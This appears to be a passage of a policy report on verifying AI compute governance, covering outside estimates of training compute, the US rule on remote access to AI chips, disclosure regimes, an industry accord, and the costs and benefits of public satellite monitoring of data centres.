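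An outside estimate can show that a model is over the limit if the model is far enough above it. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is 50 times the threshold, so even a tenfold error would leave the model well above it. With the same error, an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold, could not settle the question. The EU AI Act applies to models that developers put on the European market, so a secret model that nobody sells there could be outside the Act's duty as well as hard to detect.

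The American export rule on renting computing to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November 2026. Its threshold is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data centre that gives such companies access to more than this. For Nvidia's H100, the threshold works out as:

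12,000,000 / (1,980 × 8) = about 758 chips

With chips like those at Stargate Abilene, this much computing capacity needs only about 0.6 megawatts. Almost any AI data centre that an analyst could recognise in satellite images is therefore large enough to hold it, so the dispute would be about who rents the chips. Linked data centres count together, so a customer could not avoid the rule by splitting its work between two of them.

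The rule depends on what an exporter knows, so published evidence could have a legal effect. For example, a company filing that named a Chinese tenant would make it harder for the exporter to claim ignorance. The exporter must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

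According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also ended an authorisation scheme for approved data centres. Companies in that scheme had to accept on-site reviews by American officials, which were a possible source of inside information.

Malaysia may soon provide a better test. According to The Vanguard USA, its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Officials could compare each disclosure with customs records, electricity meters and satellite images. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report energy figures every year. Estimates based on cooling equipment could help to check the reported power.

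Audits under Illinois's law do not begin until 2028, so nobody can yet judge compliance with them. An auditor could then use outside evidence to check a company's list of its sites. Outside evidence can also help show which companies a law covers. California's law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is much easier to establish a developer's revenue from published accounts than to establish from satellite images whether it has trained such a model.

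In the one-page White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking, and to accept audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). After a meeting on 3 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies are to hire an external auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will be able to see whether the announcements appear, but satellite images and trade records cannot show whether the controls work. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

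The dialogue between the United States and China contains even less to check. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of it, which mention an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The US Treasury secretary said that President Trump and President Xi also agreed in November that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. That month, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

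The incident channel could still help with the second step. If the two governments later agreed to limit or declare their data centres, they would already have a way to send queries.

None of these five instruments requires a full list of AI data centres or limits how much computing capacity anyone may own. Baker and colleagues note that checking an ownership limit would require only each owner's declaration and some assurance that no large clusters were undeclared.

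### Who holds the evidence, and who can see it?

Most commercial satellite companies need a government licence. The United States can restrict what American companies photograph or sell on national security grounds. Until 2020, it generally kept them from selling images of Israel with pixels smaller than 2 metres. Images at that limit are too coarse for counting the fans on a chiller. In March 2025, the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been supplying. A treaty body would therefore need suppliers in several countries, including some outside the control of the states it was checking.

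Intelligence agencies may have better evidence that they cannot show without revealing how they got it. An agency can use the secret information as a tip, buy a commercial image of the same place and show that instead. Other states can examine the image, but they can't see what the agency left out. In the Iraqi case, the omitted doubts mattered as much as the published evidence. A treaty body should therefore ask a state that offers a tip whether any of its own specialists disagree.

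Bank secrecy creates a similar problem. A regulator can use a confidential suspicious activity report as a lead, then demand the seller's invoices and delivery notes, and it may be able to show those in court. An international body usually cannot demand these records, so it would have to rely on a national regulator.

Owners also have legitimate secrets. The verification equipment that Harack and colleagues want inside data centres might expose military or commercial work.

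Baker and colleagues suggest that a compliance test could report only "yes" or "no". Daley warns that someone can still combine even narrow reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements to learn more, such as how often a laboratory starts a new experiment. He wants owners to be able to verify what a checker collected, kept and passed on, but accepts that such safeguards cannot limit what an intelligence agency infers from other sources.

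Open countries such as the United States publish more of the permits, accounts and court papers that others can use against them. A treaty body that followed only these documents would mostly investigate Americans. It could correct for this by requiring the same declaration from every party and spending more of its imagery budget where documents are scarce. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite monitoring particularly for less transparent countries, and names China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

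### Should this monitoring be public?

The main argument for public monitoring is that other people can repeat it. Anyone who doubts a published count of cooling towers can buy the image and count again, but nobody outside an intelligence agency can check a secret assessment this way. Public monitoring also helps people who have no treaty or regulator acting for them. For example, residents of Memphis learned how many turbines xAI had installed because a local group's lawyers paid for a flight over the site.

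Satellite images raise only modest privacy concerns, because a person in them is only a pixel or two across. Drones and databases are more intrusive, and linked records could expose people whose only connection to a suspicious site is having worked there.

Site security is a more serious objection. Epoch AI's public image viewer outlines the generators and substations at some data centres. A saboteur could find most of this equipment on a free map, but clear labels and recent images would save time. Monitors could reduce the risk by publishing a site's estimated capacity and giving the detailed layout only to regulators and researchers who need it.

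A false accusation can damage a company's share price or start a dispute between governments, and a later correction may not undo the harm. Monitors can lower the risk by asking the owner for an explanation before they publish, and by separating what they observed from whether it was legal. The Federation of American Scientists was right about the number of turbines at Colossus, but had weaker support for calling them a clear violation. The regulator needed to know only that there were 35 turbines and no air permits, which the federation could have reported without making a legal claim.
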